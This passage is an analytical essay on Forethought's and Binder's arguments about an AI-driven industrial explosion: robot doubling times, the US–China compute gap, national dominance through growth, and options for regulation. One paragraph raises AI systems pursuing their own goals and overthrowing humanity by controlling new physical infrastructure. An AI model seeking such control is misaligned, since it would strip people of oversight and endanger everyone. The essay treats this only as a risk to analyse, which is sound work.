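Chips could be a tighter bottleneck than reducers, because chip factories are complex and take years to build. Binder, replying to this objection online as djbinder, argued that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that expanding the industry could compensate for its long lead times. He added that he hadn't investigated chips in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden within a broader industry in the data.

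The answer also depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. Binder assumes it needs about as much as a human brain, so one server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. The estimate behind this assumption has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing, replacing one worker would take about eight servers at $425,000 each. Binder agrees that this would slow growth considerably, but expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

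Metals are less of a problem. Binder expects that as the best deposits run out, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc will need two to three times as much capital for the same output. That increase, plus a smaller one for iron and other ores, would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

Oil would run short much sooner. Building an economy four times as large as today's would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. At emergency use and without construction delays, an economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year instead of 0.79, and one running on nuclear power at 0.50. The table's growth rate of 0.70 therefore understates how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth. If delays slowed a solar economy by the same proportion, it would double in about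 22 months. Four hours of storage also wouldn't last through the night. Binder's later article puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

### Who would buy the output

Consumer demand could support at least three doublings of physical output, provided that people who had lost their jobs to machines still had money to spend. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. An economy that reinvested only half its output could still double about every 20 months, along with its supply of consumer goods.

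Beyond that point, growth would depend on companies or governments that wanted more factories for their own sake, for example to keep up with rivals. Binder thinks competition would push most of them to reinvest heavily. This is plausible for the first few doublings, but reaching Forethought's upper limit on the number of robots would take about 30.

### How much faster growth could become

Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make as manufacturers produced more of them. An experience curve measures how much costs fall each time production doubles. If robots cost half as much to make, the same economy can build twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

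There are no reliable data for robots, so Forethought looks at other products. In hardware industries, costs have halved after every 1 to 2.5 doublings of production. The economy as a whole has needed about three doublings, and some chemical, energy and agricultural products have needed ten. Computer chips are an exception and needed only 0.2. The figures aren't fully comparable, because those for chips, agriculture and the whole economy measure research spending instead of units produced. Forethought estimates that the robot stock must double one to five times for its growth rate to double.

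The final speed also depends on how many robots the Earth could support, and Forethought expects energy to set that limit. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If robots were as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts, 5% of that sunlight could power 10^14 of them, or more than 12,000 for every person alive. Manufacturers have made about 10^5 humanoid robots so far, so that number could grow by nine orders of magnitude.

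Each row of the table below starts with a doubling time of one year and uses a different experience curve. The last row uses the slowest rate found in other industries, which is outside Forethought's range. The total times are based on the assumption that the growth rate rises in a step each time costs halve.

| Doublings of the stock for each halving of cost | Final doubling time | Total time to reach 10^14 robots |
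|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than a second | 2 years |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6 years |
| 5 | 6 days | 10 years |
| 10 | 6.5 weeks | 17.5 years |

A doubling time of less than a second is physically absurd, so the experience curve must stop applying before that. If each halving instead took ten doublings, the final doubling time would be more than six weeks rather than days. Forethought's conclusion that robots could double in days or weeks therefore depends heavily on the number of doublings per halving, which nobody has measured for robots.

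The calculation also assumes that everything the robots need could improve as much as the robots themselves. Forethought warns that factories or infrastructure might have a less favourable experience curve. Even with the same curve, they have less room to improve, because people have already built so many of them. Forethought estimates that world energy use could grow only by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If costs halved with every three doublings, power plants would become about 10 to 20 times cheaper. That would shorten a one-year doubling time to between two and a half and five weeks, rather than nine hours.

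Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows this with a simple model, g = a × e^(−gL), where g is the growth rate, a is the growth rate without delays, and L is the time before new equipment starts work. With a half-year delay and a = 0.8 per year, the economy doubles in about 14 months. If machines became ten times as productive, it would double in three and a half months, only four times as fast. Doubling in days would require new factories to start work within days of their parts being made, however cheap the robots were.

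Forethought looks at living things to check whether such speeds are possible. Some bacteria can double in hours, but they may be too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days, and rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, can double in about six weeks. So complex things can reproduce quickly, and even faster reproduction may be possible, since evolution may not have found the fastest design. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while a robot economy would have to collect its own energy and refine its own metals. A typical solar panel today takes about a year to generate the energy that went into making it, so a solar-powered economy could match rats or fruit flies only with panels that take far less energy to make.

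## Who would hold power in each scenario, and what governments could act on

Each type of intelligence explosion needs different inputs, and the owners of those inputs could influence how it unfolds. A software explosion needs only existing chips and the algorithms that run on them. Forethought expects whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms to progress faster and reach more advanced AI first. The explosion would most likely happen in the US, which has most of the world's AI computing power and most of the leading developers. If it were large enough, one country or even one company could pull far ahead.

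An AI-technology explosion would leave the same owners in direct control, but they would need new chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands play large parts in making them, so companies and governments there would have indirect influence. For example, even if the Netherlands couldn't run an explosion itself, it could slow one by stopping ASML from exporting its lithography machines.

A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely of the three types, because it also needs mines, construction companies and power plants. Forethought thinks it is more likely than the others to involve China and Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia. Power would be spread among countries and companies, but not necessarily among people. Robots would be doing the physical work by then, so miners and builders could no longer exert pressure by going on strike.

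### How far ahead the US is in computing power

The US had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15% when Forethought published the essays, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) offers a more recent comparison, between Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of Horinger's cooling equipment to estimate how much power its buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that it had the computing capacity of about 81,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and even the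 top of the range would be only about an eighth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Two sites can't show each country's total computing power, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as NVIDIA. All this supports Forethought's view that a software explosion would most likely happen in the US. The US lead is partly a result of its export controls, which have held back Huawei's chips.

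China's advantage is in electricity, and its huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap with the US in AI (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Extra electricity would do little in a software explosion if China lacked the chips to use it, but in a full-stack explosion it could power the mines, factories and robots needed to make more chips.

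### Why authoritarian countries might be favoured

Forethought suggests that authoritarian countries might generally have an advantage over democracies in a full-stack explosion, because the winners would be countries able and willing to expand their industry quickly. That takes a strong industrial base and permissive regulation. An authoritarian government can more easily override people who object to a new mine or power plant. Satellite images show that data centres have replaced villages at Horinger. Denain and Rivière's estimate that new robot factories take much less time to build in China than in the West also fits this view.

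The evidence is stronger for China than for authoritarian countries generally. Many authoritarian countries have little industry, while democracies such as Germany, Japan and South Korea have a lot. Democracies have also expanded production very quickly in wartime, so some of their slowness is a choice they could reverse.

Even so, a country could lose the race to advanced AI and win the industrial one. Suppose two countries start with equally large industries. The first automates its factories two years earlier, but because permits and construction are slow, its output doubles only every two years. Once the second country starts, its output doubles every year, so it would draw level two years after starting and be twice as large after four. This could happen only if the second country can get AI good enough to run its factories and the first doesn't use its better AI to speed up construction.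 It is most plausible in the gradual scenario, where software and chip technology alone can't produce acceleration.

### Why the speed of physical growth matters

Forethought warns that a country that led in AI and robotics could turn fast physical growth into a decisive economic and military advantage. Binder points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Robots could also replace most of the workers who make weapons and many of the soldiers who use them, so a small country with automated industry could have more firepower than a much larger one without it. The size of existing industry still matters, because a country that started with half as much as its rival would have only twice the production after a two-year head start.

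Forethought also worries about AI systems that pursue their own goals. Many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity require it to control new physical infrastructure, so faster growth could make a takeover possible sooner. More energy and chips would also speed up the intelligence explosion. Some technologies might not advance much until physical growth is under way, because researchers would need more facilities for experiments.

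### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone. Davidson describes the essay as speculative and sets military considerations aside. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

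The argument starts with countries that neither trade nor copy one another's technology. Each country's output follows the same equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the country's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows an invented example with k = 0.01 and time in years.

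| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay at 2. In this equation, the larger economy becomes infinite in year 50, which cannot happen because factories take time to build. But even if neither economy could grow faster than 10% a year, the larger one would reach that rate 50 years before the smaller one and end up about 150 times its size.

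Trade changes the result, because countries that trade with each other grow as one larger economy. The US produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a bloc three times as large and outgrow the US. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the US could come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the US about 70%. (This figure works if US output, now 25% of the world's, grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third of it to eight thirds.) The US and its allies together already produce more than half. China could also pass half, especially if advanced AI requires a huge industrial expansion.

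Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. If the US stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a US with more than half of total output would still have more than half if every country's output fell to a third. It could also decouple gradually, or use the threat of decoupling to get a favourable trade deal. If the economy doubled every year or faster, growth would soon make up the losses.

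The reply assumes that everyone loses equally. Suppose the US produced 60% of world output and lost two thirds of its own output, while the rest of the world lost one third. The US share would fall to 43%, and the other countries could outgrow it. The strength of the leader's threat to stop trading therefore depends on how well it can replace its imports.

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Everyone else can copy discoveries that the leader has to make itself, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the US in the twentieth century. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Competitors can also train their own models on the output of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

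American companies would also have good reasons to spread the technology themselves. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the US, so AI companies could earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might direct German workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales.

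But copying might be too slow to help. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than it does today and engineers elsewhere still needed months to understand each product, their copies would be obsolete before they reached the market. The result therefore depends on whether the other countries have AI nearly as good as the leader's, which they might get by buying access or by catching up once the leader's software progress slows.

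Outgrowing the world would require more than half of world output, a willingness to accept short-term losses, and a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Davidson thinks the most likely route is for the US and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. China and its allies could try to outgrow the US and its allies in the same way. A small group that had seized power in the US, with obedient AI systems running the government and economy, might also try.

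Members of a bloc might fear that some of them would later outgrow the others. Of 100 people with equal wealth, 51 could outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent a split.

A country with 99% of world output might still not dominate the others. North Korea's nuclear weapons already deter countries with far larger economies, so the leader would need a way to neutralise such weapons. An economic lead might also be temporary, because other countries could catch up once the leader's technology neared its physical limits. But Davidson suggests that a leader with 90% of world output could make its lead permanent by claiming 90% of the solar system's resources.

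A single company could in theory do the same. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month monopoly on the best AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by the end, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled every year, the same growth would take nine years. Davidson would bet against a company doing this, but later added that it was more plausible than the essay first suggested, because a software explosion might improve robot technology before the nine months began.

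### Competition between states and the role of citizens

Governments could decide to prevent an industrial explosion, but Binder doubts they would stick to that decision. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build in the next state. If the US banned them and China didn't, China would soon have far more industry. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the necessary AI and robots. Any country that went ahead would be much richer within a few years.

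This is a good argument against restraint by one country alone. It is weaker against an agreement among the countries that make advanced chips, because for now very few countries could supply chips to anyone who wanted to break it. The agreement would become harder to enforce as more countries learned to make the chips.

Binder also expects automation to weaken citizens within their own countries. Governments have needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given them a reason to listen to their citizens. Rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, and Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Norway, however, was a democracy before it became rich in oil and has remained one, which suggests that countries with strong institutions might keep them if they set rules early for sharing the new wealth. Binder does not think citizens'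 loss of power is inevitable, and expects the main obstacles to a good outcome to be political.

### What governments could regulate

Forethought's two essays describe strategic consequences but don't offer a policy programme, so the following points about regulation are inferences from the inputs each type of explosion needs.

In a software explosion, governments could regulate research at AI labs and the use of large data centres. They could require labs to report how much of their research AI does, or to get permission before handing over more of it. Only a few companies would be involved, and Cottier and Bye's work shows that outsiders can locate large data centres in satellite images. But the images can't show whether the chips are doing research or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the labs. This would have to be arranged in advance, because the explosion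 might take only months. Export controls would do little about chips that companies had already installed. Governments can act quickly on individual models. Binder notes that the US temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, but such controls don't prevent a developer from using its own model for research.

An AI-technology explosion would also give governments ways to intervene in the chip supply chain. They could restrict exports of manufacturing equipment or set conditions on the use of AI in chip research. Making and installing new chips takes many months, so governments would have more time to act. They would also have to cooperate, because the important companies are in several countries. Restrictions give excluded countries a reason to develop their own chips, as Huawei is doing in China.

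In a full-stack explosion, the main things to regulate would be factories, energy and robots. Governments already issue building permits, approve power plants and set safety rules for machinery. They could also use taxes and competition law to influence who owns the robots and who benefits from them. Construction would be visible and would probably take years at first, but Binder's argument about competition would apply most strongly here because so many countries could take part.

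In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits would directly restrict a software explosion, but they might not prevent an industrial one, because Binder's calculations assume only that AI can do the work people do, not that it surpasses them.

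China's proposed export controls cover more of the inputs. The draft of 16 October would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, including 23 in AI and 12 in solar power, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft includes some large models and AI agents, as well as methods for designing advanced AI chips, so it covers software, chips and energy. Davidson thinks a country would need to make this kind of effort to stop technology from spreading if it were to outgrow the others. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts access to models through application programming interfaces, which let customers' software use a model over the internet. Foreign companies could therefore still run their factories with Chinese models,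 and competitors could still train on the output.
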